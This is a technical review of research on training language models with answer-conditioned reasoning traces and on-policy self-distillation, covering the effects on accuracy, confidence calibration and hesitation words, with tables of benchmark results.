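| How the model wrote the traces | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
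|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, told to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, told to derive first | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, final-check instruction | 93.7% |
| Answer shown, out-of-band instruction | 94.3% |

This is strong evidence against the claim that a trace makes bad training data just because its writer saw the answer. The model saw the answer in all of the last four rows, yet the loss ranges from about 16 points to less than one. The damage depended mainly on whether the prompt told the model to work toward the answer. The paper's shorthand, "answer leakage", therefore emphasizes showing the model the answer, which did less harm than telling the model to work toward it.

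Seeing the answer may still lower the score somewhat. The two neutral versions used a slightly different training setup, and they scored about two points lower than a single run in that setup with hidden answers, which scored 96.2%.

A larger limitation is that Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems without help, so under a neutral instruction it could ignore the answer and work as usual. STaR uses the hint on problems the model cannot solve, where the hint is useful only if the model relies partly on the answer. The ablation doesn't show whether a neutral instruction would be as safe on those problems.

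### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to hide the answer and use it only to filter finished traces. This barely lowered Qwen3-8B's score, but it provides no traces for problems the model can't solve. If the answer has to be visible, the derive-first instruction recovers 11.8 of the 16.2 points lost. Dropping the traces that mention the answer early helps less. The model trained on the remaining 497 traces scored 86.2%.

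Developers can also screen a model before using it to write traces, by measuring how much its answer-first rate rises when the answer is visible. Across eight models, this rise had a correlation of 0.96 with the later loss. For an NVIDIA model left out of the fit, the predicted loss was 17.4 points and the actual loss was 17.6. Eight models is a small sample, and the researchers excluded a ninth, which had the largest rise, because it broke down after training on either kind of trace.

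Another option is to reveal only the beginning of a worked solution. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the model continue from this opening and keeps the result if it is correct. Like TRICE, it treats the model's own correct traces as the ideal training data. A longer opening makes success more likely but leaves less for the model to write, so the method uses successful continuations to learn how much to reveal. With Qwen3-8B, it solved 70.0% of problems across five mathematics benchmarks at least once in 12 attempts, the best result among the methods compared, though its average accuracy per attempt was slightly below the best. A teacher that has seen the answer can also score the student's own traces instead of writing traces itself.

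### What a filter on final answers misses

Every trace in the main comparison ended in the right answer, so the filter could not distinguish the set that preserved accuracy from the set that lowered it by 16 points. The filter also can't detect poor reasoning unrelated to a visible answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models on synthetic word problems for which a program can check every step. All the training traces were valid, but on the hardest test problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning, similarly found that training on another model's traces improved the answers but worsened the written reasoning, even in cases where the answer was correct both before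 and after training.

Checking every step would catch such errors, but it would not reliably identify harmful training data. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces whose words they had lightly shuffled. None of the traces it wrote was valid, yet its accuracy on the hardest problems was 60.1%, compared with 58.0% after training on clean traces. And a justification written backward from the answer can be valid at every step. Developers who reuse traces therefore also need to know what the writer could see and what instructions its prompt contained.

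## Learning from a copy of the model that has seen the answer

A model that already knows the answer can write reasoning toward it without doing the work of finding it. On-policy self-distillation reduces this risk by having the student, the copy of the model that sees only the question, write the attempt. The teacher, the copy that has also seen the answer, only predicts each next token of that attempt. The method is called "on-policy" because the student learns from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes.

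### How the student learns from its own attempt

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced the version known as OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation). Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, break its training loop into these steps:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the problem, the reference solution, an instruction to reason for itself, and then the student's attempt. A single pass yields its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
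3. At each position, the program measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. It caps how much any one vocabulary token can add, then averages over the attempt.
4. The program updates the student's weights to reduce this average.

Suppose the student in the car problem has written "speed =" and gives "8" and "5" a probability of 0.5 each. The teacher, which has seen "8/5", gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Ignoring the cap, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Reducing it makes "8" more likely at that point, even if the student wrote "5".

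Unlike GRPO, OPSD gives separate feedback on each token, even when every attempt fails. It also needs less text, because it uses one short attempt per problem, while the GRPO runs in the original comparison used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. However, each OPSD update takes about twice as long. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Robert and Qader cite 20.6 seconds for OPSD and 11.2 seconds for GRPO.

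In the original experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% at its best checkpoint and was 41.1% at the end of training. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Robert and Qader warn that two random seeds can give scores up to 15 points apart.

Other methods give the teacher different information. SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), gives it feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from running the student's program, though researchers have also used SDPO with the reference answer. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's instead of staying frozen. SDFT (Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning) gives the teacher a demonstration of the task, to add new skills and knowledge to a model over time.

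π-Distill, from Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, deals with a practical obstacle. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, so others can see which actions an agent took but not why. In π-Distill, the teacher sees such a list of actions, for example the tools that a successful agent called, and writes its own attempts at the task. Training rewards the teacher for succeeding and penalizes it for straying from what the student would write. At the same time, the student learns from the teacher's attempts. Both roles share one set of weights. Penaloza and colleagues also test a version in which the student writes the attempts and earns a reward for completing the task. They call this version OPSD too, although the original OPSD has no such reward.

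### What the teacher's preferences should mean

Suppose the teacher's only extra information is the reference answer a. The student has written the text s in reply to question q, and v is a possible next token. There are two ways to calculate the probability that v comes next and that the answer is a:

p(v | q, s) × p(a | q, s, v) = p(a | q, s) × p(v | q, s, a)

Rearranging gives a form of Bayes' rule:

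p(v | q, s, a) / p(v | q, s) = p(a | q, s, v) / p(a | q, s)

The left side is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. The right side is the factor by which the token raises the likelihood of the answer, averaged over the ways the attempt might continue. If a token raises this likelihood from 0.2 to 0.3, the teacher should give the token 1.5 times the probability the student does, for instance 0.6 instead of 0.4.

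Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, prove this identity and show that the logarithms of the ratios add up over a trace. Suppose three successive tokens move the answer's likelihood from 0.2 to 0.3, then down to 0.15, then up to 0.9. Their scores are ln 1.5 = 0.41, ln 0.5 = −0.69 and ln 6 = 1.79. The total is ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, which is the log-probability reward for the trace minus the answer's log-probability before any reasoning. In theory, self-distillation therefore works like a log-probability reward that also identifies which tokens raised or lowered the answer's likelihood.

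The identity requires the teacher's and student's predictions to belong to a single consistent set of probabilities. Both come from the same network reading different prompts, and training doesn't guarantee that they are consistent, so Shen and colleagues call the assumption an interpretation. A solution in the prompt can also change how a model writes, as well as how it solves the problem. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that some students, given only the question, wrote phrases such as "the given solution". Having the solution in its prompt makes the teacher more likely to use that phrase, but using it seems unlikely to raise the probability of the right answer.

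When the teacher sees a whole worked solution, even perfectly consistent probabilities would favor tokens that make that solution more likely. A student that solves a quadratic equation by completing the square could score badly if the reference factors it, although both methods work. *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem of this kind. According to the summary in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher followed the reference solution more closely than it followed correctness. Much of the supervision fell on punctuation and common function words, and the loss per token was indistinguishable between correct and incorrect attempts.

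Surface cues can also raise the answer's likelihood. In a programming example from Shen and colleagues, the score rewarded the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" as strongly as the choice of algorithm. To correct this, their method, CREDIT, has the teacher score the same attempt with a different problem in the prompt, then subtracts a tenth of that log-probability from the original score. Words that would suit any problem lose the most. CREDIT had the best overall results in their tests on programming, science and tool use.

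### Testing whether the scores follow correctness

If the scores identify good reasoning, correct attempts should score higher on average than incorrect ones. Nguyen and colleagues checked this in two settings by measuring AUC (another name for AUROC), which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Biology (SciKnowEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
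| What the teacher saw | Explanations written by another model | The reference answer |
| AUC | 0.505 | 0.924 answering directly, 0.813 reasoning first |
| Accuracy after training | 24.2–33.9%, against 64.2% with only a correctness reward | 58.3% answering directly (from 31.5%), 54.3% reasoning first (from 26.3%) |

On AIME, another language model read each attempt, the reference solution and the verifier's verdict, then wrote one helpful explanation and one that was plausible but wrong. Each token's score was the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations. Nguyen and colleagues combined this score with the correctness reward in five ways, and all five did at least 30 points worse than the correctness reward alone. A separate model with the same inputs picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained enough information to judge the attempts.

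The two settings differ in model, subject, scoring formula and training method, so the comparison doesn't show that a reference answer works and explanations fail. The helpful AIME explanations hid some of the numbers and often included formatting advice, while the wrong ones stated their numbers outright, so the score could reflect these differences in presentation. In biology, a teacher that has read "The correct answer is B" will tend to favor an attempt that ends in B. This alone could produce a high AUC, even if the score depends little on the reasoning before the answer. The biology test also had only 50 questions and no comparison with a correctness reward.

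With only the helpful explanation in the teacher's context, the average score was negative for both correct (−0.033) and incorrect (−0.050) mathematics attempts. Negative averages are expected because the log-ratio, averaged over the student's own choices, equals minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can never be positive. In the earlier example, if there is only one alternative to the token that the teacher favors, the average is 0.4 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.6 ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.08. The useful quantity is the gap between correct and incorrect attempts, which was only 0.017 in the mathematics results.

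Explanations written after reading an attempt can also match its wording, whether or not the attempt is right. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried explanations based on a different attempt at the same problem. This removed the overlap in wording but did not produce a reliable score. The AUC was 0.512 for one version and 0.416 for another, compared with 0.588 when the explanation was about the same attempt.

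Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested teachers that saw reference solutions, a setup closer to the original OPSD. They tested two signals and two sizes of teacher on three problem sets covering logic puzzles and mathematics. In all twelve combinations, the confidence interval for how well the signal separated correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem included chance.

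The researchers also measured how strongly the teacher's predictions shifted just after the first mistake in each wrong attempt, which language models had marked. They expressed this in standard deviations from the shifts after sound sentences in the same attempt. With the reference solution in context, the shift ranged from −0.17 to +0.21 across three models and three sets of problems, so the teachers' predictions shifted about as much after a mistake as after a sound sentence. When the teacher was instead given a critique by GPT-5.2 that quoted the faulty sentence, the shift was between 0.63 and 1.20.

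Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that a model has to search for a mistake, which it can do by writing but not in a single scoring pass. Critiques that the models wrote of their own attempts helped less, with shifts of 0.13 to 0.54. A critique that quotes a sentence would make a teacher react at that sentence anyway, so the larger shift partly reflects the quotation. The critic still had to find the right sentence. GPT-5.2 came within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of attempts, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in only about 20% when it criticized its own work.

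### Training with the solution to a different problem

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested whether OPSD's gains come from the teacher seeing the solution. They gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the example was not a hint. The student still saw only its own problem, and the rest of the training was the same.

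This worked as well as the real solution, or better. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition), Qwen3-8B scored 20.4% before training, 31.1% after OPSD and 41.4% after training with other problems' solutions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the averages were 36.9%, 40.5% and 41.2%. With Qwen3-4B, the researchers tried many more contexts:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average accuracy after training |
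|---|---|
| (No training) | 18.7% |
| The problem's own solution (OPSD) | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| One algebra solution, reused for every problem | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error added | 29.6% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| The correct final answer only | 15.3% |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |

A single algebra example can't contain the answers to thousands of problems, so most of the improvement must come from how a mathematical example changes the teacher's predictions in general, for instance through its style or the way it organizes a solution. Showing the teacher only the correct answer lowered accuracy, so the answer was neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement here. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) did not find this problem with a related method. Qwen3-4B scored 76.8%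 on AIME 2024 with a teacher that saw only the answer, and 77.3% with one that also saw the reasoning.

Ichihara and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences in the table mean little. The last row is puzzling because a teacher with exactly the same input as the student would at first give the same probabilities, leaving the student nothing to learn, yet accuracy fell to almost zero. The cap on each token's contribution may be partly responsible. If the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, a student that matches it has a loss of 0. A student that gives one of them 0.99 would have a loss of 1.61 without the cap, but the cap of 0.05 from the original OPSD reduces this to −0.29, which is lower than the loss for matching the teacher. Small deviations could therefore grow in some runs whatever the teacher's input, although no experiment here isolates this effect.

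Some of the low scores also come from answers that never end. Responses averaged about 19,000 tokens after training with the 1 + 1 example, compared with 6,400 after training with the algebra solution. The physics examples led to many repetitive responses and badly formatted answers. A suitable example may help partly by keeping the student's writing orderly.

For the smallest model, there is another explanation. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, which Qwen calls thinking mode. In the original OPSD setup for Qwen3-1.7B, the student answers directly while the teacher scores in thinking mode, so the two disagree even if the teacher has no extra information. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference contributes by training Qwen3-1.7B with several kinds of reference and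 testing it in thinking mode on new problems.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain over the untrained model, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens | 2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain occurred without any reference. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but this was not statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons. In a different model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace did add 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the model before training.

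*Shuffled OPSD* (Zheng and Dou, 2026) went further by shuffling the words of the problem that both copies read, while using the same mixture of modes and a worked example from an unrelated problem. Qwen3-1.7B then averaged 42.8% on the same three competitions, compared with 39.3% for ordinary OPSD and 35.7% before training. Removing the problem entirely still gave 41.8%. With no problem in the prompt, the teacher cannot have been correcting the student's solution to it. The effects were smaller in larger models. Qwen3-8B averaged 60.7% before training, 63.1% with OPSD, 64.4% with shuffled problems and 62.2% with no problem.

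The difference in modes can't explain every gain, because Ichihara and colleagues' 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved with both copies answering directly. But in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a student trained with both copies answering directly ended up 0.9 points worse at direct answers and 2.3 points better in thinking mode, which it had not practiced. A gain after self-distillation can therefore come from making existing abilities easier to use in another mode.

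### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

A teacher can also use its extra information successfully without passing on anything useful. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves this with a simple game. A response is a string of zeros and ones, and it is correct if all its digits are the same. The student picks every digit at random, so a four-digit response is correct one time in eight and a ten-digit response one time in 512.

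The teacher sees the student's finished response and always predicts its last digit. If the student wrote 0110, the teacher predicts 0 at every position. If the teacher wrote a response itself, it would write 0000 and always be right. But the student has to predict each digit without seeing the last one. After writing 01, it is equally likely to end with a 0 or a 1, so the teacher predicts 0 next half the time and 1 the other half. The student matches the teacher best by predicting the average, which is 50% for 0 and 50% for 1. It already did that, so perfect training leaves it unchanged.

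In general, the student matches the teacher best by predicting the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the hidden information could be, given what the student can see. Training can't remove the disagreement that remains. In the game, the loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, at every position, even though the student has nothing left to learn.

The hidden information in this example is the student's own future text. A reference solution, by contrast, stays the same in every attempt at a problem, so nothing has to cancel out on average, and the student can match the teacher on a training problem by memorizing the solution. On a new problem, the student can use only what it can work out from the question, so a teacher's success rate is weak evidence that its student will improve.

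Feng and colleagues use this analysis to design a better teacher. Their method, also called PAST, shows the teacher the student's full attempt and the reference solution, and trains the teacher before it teaches the student. On correct attempts, the teacher learns to preserve the student's predictions. On failed ones, it learns to find continuations that reach the right answer and that the student might plausibly have written. With Qwen3-1.7B, PAST averaged 48.4% over three competitions, compared with 42.8% for OPSD, 40.5% for GRPO and 38.6% before training. Showing the attempt to an untrained teacher added only 0.6 points to OPSD, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. With Qwen3-4B, PAST beat OPSD by only 0.8 points in a single run.

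### Where self-distillation succeeds

The best evidence for self-distillation comes from science and tool use. Shen and colleagues compared SDPO and CREDIT with GRPO on questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science, using Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The teacher saw the reference answer, and both methods clearly beat GRPO across these subjects. Gains in mathematics have been less consistent, as many of the same researchers acknowledge in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026).

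Penaloza and colleagues tested π-Distill on travel planning and on customer service for an online shop. It beat the usual approach of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that approach could use the stronger agent's full reasoning and π-Distill could use only the agent's actions. It also improved results on eight tool-use tasks that were not used in training. Training rewarded successful attempts as well as using the teacher's extra information. That information could help by leading to successes that the model would rarely find by itself, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

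Several other methods use a verifier to keep the teacher's scores tied to correctness. In RLSD, as Maniparambil and colleagues explain, the verifier determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and the teacher's scores determine only how much each token's probability changes. RLCSD compares the teacher's predictions given a correct attempt with its predictions given a wrong one, so that effects common to both cancel out. SC-GRPO multiplies the correctness reward at each token by a weight that depends on how much the teacher and student disagree.

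All five failed AIME runs included a correctness reward, so including one isn't enough to make self-distillation safe. In three of them, the training program added a token score between −0.5 and 0.5 to the credit for the whole attempt. If seven of eight attempts are correct, each correct one beats the average of the others by 1 − 6/7, or 0.14. A token score of −0.5 turns this into −0.36, so training makes that token less likely even though the attempt was correct. Multiplying the credit by a positive weight can't reverse its sign, but it can still emphasize the wrong tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the weights can change the direction of the whole update.

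*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studied how to choose the teacher's information before training, comparing 16 kinds on three sets of agent tasks with three student models. Information was more likely to help the student if the teacher's disagreement with the student was concentrated on steps where the student had gone wrong. This was a better guide than how much the information improved the teacher's own performance, which was unreliable because a leaked answer can help the teacher without helping the student. Combining good information with GRPO worked better than GRPO alone, especially early in training. Later the information became redundant, and on small datasets it could encourage overfitting.

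These benefits also depend on what the student writes in training. When Zhang and colleagues had the student write long reasoning traces instead of short direct answers, the same references that had raised accuracy in thinking mode lowered it. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports relative losses of up to 17% in five models that reason at length. These losses may be related to how a teacher that has seen the answer treats hesitation.

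## What self-distillation does to doubt and confidence

A language model's doubt can show in its stated confidence, in its token probabilities, and in words such as "wait" or "maybe" in its reasoning. These signals can disagree, as when a model gives 99% probability to "maybe" as its next word.

A teacher that has seen the answer can affect a model's stated confidence, its words of hesitation and its token probabilities, and researchers have mostly studied these separately. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counted words of hesitation. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues) counted such words and also examined the teacher's token probabilities.

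### Why a teacher with the answer is more certain

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the student picks the right one half the time. The teacher also sees a hint, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The teacher is right 90% of the time with a good hint and 10% of the time with a bad one.

Write X for the question, Z for the teacher's extra information, A for the response, and R for whether the response is correct (1 or 0). The student's success rate is μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X), and the teacher's is μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z). Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about them:

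1. The teacher's success rate cannot be computed from the question alone. If Z carries information about R that X does not, no function g(X) always equals μ_T(X, Z). The guess with the smallest average squared error is μ(X), and the remaining error is E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)], which is above zero. In the example, the best guess is 0.5, which is always off by 0.4.
2. The teacher's predictions have lower entropy on average. If Z carries information about A that X does not, then H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X) < H(A | X). Here H is entropy, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about A. In the example, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47.
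3. The teacher's success rate overstates the student's. Developers choose helpful information, so for every question the average of μ_T(X, Z) is at least μ(X), and for some it is higher. It follows that E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0. If training uses only the good hints, the teacher's rate is 0.9 and the student's is still 0.5.

The last proposition nearly restates its assumption, but the argument for overconfidence depends on it. A student that learned the best guess of the teacher's success rate would be perfectly calibrated with both kinds of hint, outputting 0.5. The best guess rises to 0.9 with only good hints.

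None of the propositions covers the confidence a teacher would state after reading a student's attempt. A teacher that checked a wrong attempt against the correct answer could state a confidence near zero. Its average confidence over many attempts would match the student's accuracy. Real teachers seem to be poor at this check. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qwen3 models read a worked solution and the opening of an attempt, which already contained an error. When asked whether the attempt was correct so far, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of these openings.

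The teacher may also be certain simply because it copies the confidence in the demonstration it is shown. In the tool-use prompt for SDFT that Zhang and colleagues print, that demonstration ends with a stated confidence of 1.0.

The proposition about entropy concerns the teacher's probabilities over responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that a student trained to match them becomes too sure of its own tokens and then states too high a confidence. Training does not always affect entropy so simply. Robert and Qader report that a self-distilled Qwen3-8B had higher token entropy than a version trained with GRPO, although its solutions were less diverse. Self-distillation raised its average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

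### Stated confidence before and after training

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to end each response with a confidence between 0 and 1. The models had to answer chemistry questions and choose the right software tool for a request. They were trained with SDFT, whose teacher sees a demonstration, and with SDPO, whose teacher here sees a successful attempt by the student. Each cell shows stated confidence, accuracy and the gap between them, in percentage points.

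| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 89.7 / 31.0 / 58.7 | 97.2 / 49.1 / 48.1 | 93.5 / 80.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen, tool use | 97.1 / 64.7 / 32.4 | 99.6 / 67.6 / 32.0 | 97.3 / 66.2 / 31.1 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 83.1 / 33.8 / 49.3 | 88.2 / 45.2 / 43.0 | 94.9 / 63.0 / 31.9 |
| Olmo, tool use | 91.1 / 54.4 / 36.7 | 98.1 / 67.6 / 30.5 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 30.5 |

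Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, although it was already far too high. Zhang and colleagues write that self-distillation widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, but in their results the gap shrank every time because accuracy rose more than confidence. For Qwen on chemistry, SDFT raised confidence by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.587 to 0.486. If confidence had stayed at 89.7%, the gap would have fallen to 40.6 points instead of 48.1. The results therefore support the claim that self-distillation leaves models badly overconfident, but not that it worsens their calibration.

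Calibration can improve while confidence becomes less informative. Zhang and colleagues measure the chance that a right answer gets a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as failures, so a model that always gives a confidence of 1.0 scores zero. For Qwen on tool use, SDFT lowered this score from 0.396 to 0.085, which means the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence. On chemistry, Qwen's score rose from 0.307 to 0.387. Olmo's score fell on chemistry and rose on tool use.

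Showing that the teacher's extra information caused the rise in confidence would require repeating the training with a teacher that lacks that information. The nearest comparison here is GRPO, which has no teacher. SDPO had a lower calibration error than GRPO in three of the four cases. For Qwen, the error was 0.157 with SDPO and 0.169 with GRPO on chemistry, and 0.298 and 0.304 on tool use. Overconfidence of this size can therefore arise without an informed teacher.

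*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, tracked a related measure during training. The model predicts whether each attempt will succeed before a verifier checks it. With ordinary SDPO on science questions, the share of predicted successes that failed fell from 75.3% in the first five training steps to 34.2% in the last five. Much of this could again come from higher accuracy, since even a model that always predicts success is wrong less often as it gets more answers right. In longer tasks with several rounds of interaction, the most common error was predicting failure on attempts that succeeded.

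*The Illusion of Certainty* also describes overconfidence as a "scaling law" that holds even for the most advanced models. In its chemistry test of twelve models from early 2026 or earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9% of the time but stated an average confidence of 99.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, however, had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error, with accuracy and average confidence both at 83.8%. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. A highly capable model can therefore be well calibrated. Without details of how the developers trained these models, the results can't link any overconfidence to self-distillation.

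### Training on the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning but replaces the confidence it encourages:

1. The student answers a question eight times, and a verifier checks the answers. If six are right, the success rate is 0.75.
2. The training program takes an attempt by the student and replaces its stated confidence with 0.75.
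3. It makes the same replacement in the material the teacher reads.
4. Self-distillation then continues as usual on the revised text.

SDPO needs little extra computation because it already samples several attempts per question, while SDFT needs eight more. With four or fewer attempts, the success rate can take only a few values, and the trained model stayed overconfident. If no verifier is available, the program can count how often the student's answers match the teacher's. With SDFT on Qwen, this worked almost as well, with a calibration error on chemistry of 0.271, compared with 0.266 using a verifier.

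The table gives the gap between confidence and accuracy in points, followed by the calibration error. A negative gap means the model is underconfident on average.

| Model and task | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | +48.1 / 0.486 | −11.8 / 0.266 | +12.9 / 0.157 | −3.3 / 0.141 |
| Qwen, tool use | +32.0 / 0.321 | −0.7 / 0.228 | +31.1 / 0.298 | −5.7 / 0.133 |
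| Olmo, chemistry | +43.0 / 0.429 | +8.1 / 0.176 | +31.9 / 0.286 | +22.7 / 0.241 |
| Olmo, tool use | +30.5 / 0.304 | +17.0 / 0.177 | +30.5 / 0.314 | +11.0 / 0.180 |

Calibration error fell in every case, and accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +4.7 points. On chemistry with Qwen, RLCR, which directly rewards accurate confidence, was about as well calibrated as SDPO with CaOPD, but it was only 65.8% accurate, compared with 80.3%.

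The average gap can be small even when errors are large, because confidence that is too high on some answers offsets confidence that is too low on others. For Qwen on tool use, SDFT with CaOPD has a gap of only −0.7 points but a calibration error of 0.228. On chemistry, the same combination has a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%. The SDPO version does much better, with a Brier score of 0.134, compared with the 0.158 it would get by always stating its average accuracy.

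CaOPD can also replace overconfidence with underconfidence:

- The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right about 58% of the time but stated a confidence of roughly 30%. Zhang and colleagues say this faithfully reflects the model's limits, but it understates its accuracy by 28 points.
- After training on both tasks in turn, Olmo was right on 67.6% of tool-use requests and stated 42.7%. Its calibration error, 0.285, was hardly better than the 0.294 from SDFT alone, and its Brier score was worse (0.331 against 0.294).

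The lower confidence also doesn't always carry over to a new task. After Qwen was trained with CaOPD only on chemistry, its stated confidence on tool use was still 95.4%, but its accuracy was 64.7%.

Because the target is the success rate for a question, a right and a wrong attempt at the same question get the same confidence. The model can learn from this target which questions are hard for it, but not which of its attempts went wrong.

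*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) provides more evidence that the choice of target matters. It trained copies of one model on the same kind of self-written responses but with different confidence labels. A copy trained on the model's own stated confidence reproduced it. Another was trained on the estimates of a probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations, and its stated confidence moved close to those estimates. Self-distillation therefore doesn't have to raise stated confidence.

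Zhang and colleagues expect CaOPD to leave the token probabilities in the reasoning intact, because the confidence comes at the end of the response. Their evidence, that accuracy did not fall, is indirect. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the confidence, so training the confidence could still change those probabilities.

### How much a worked solution reduces hesitation

Kim and colleagues studied doubt within the reasoning itself by counting ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". They chose these words by having GPT-5 extract expressions of doubt from 9,600 reasoning traces by eight models.

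They then tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, under four conditions on 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Hesitation words | Hesitation words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
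| A correct solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The full solution, which gave the model a complete line of reasoning to follow, removed 95% of the hesitation words. Most of that drop came from shorter responses, but hesitation per 1,000 tokens still fell by about two thirds. A short solution without the trace raised accuracy to 78% but barely changed how often the model hesitated, so having the answer available is not enough to make a model stop hesitating.

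To test whether losing this hesitation matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct responses written without help or 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided responses | Trained on responses written with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
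| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023, an easier competition | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

All the training responses were correct, so the damage came from how the model wrote them. But the responses differed in length as well as hesitation, averaging about 12,000 tokens when the model worked unaided and about 2,000 when it could see the solution. A model that can see the solution can also skip the search for a method.

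The results were similar when the student wrote its own attempts and a teacher with the solution scored them, as in SDPO:

- For the DeepSeek model, accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0% and from 89.3% to 91.1%. The loss was smaller when the teacher's solution did not include the reasoning trace.
- For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, SDPO lowered accuracy below its starting level. GRPO also made the model hesitate less, but its accuracy stayed roughly stable, so some of the original hesitation was unnecessary.
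- For Qwen3-8B answering directly, SDPO lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 25% to 23%.

These runs used a fixed teacher. When the teacher was slowly updated to follow the student, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further. Kim and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a still more confident teacher.

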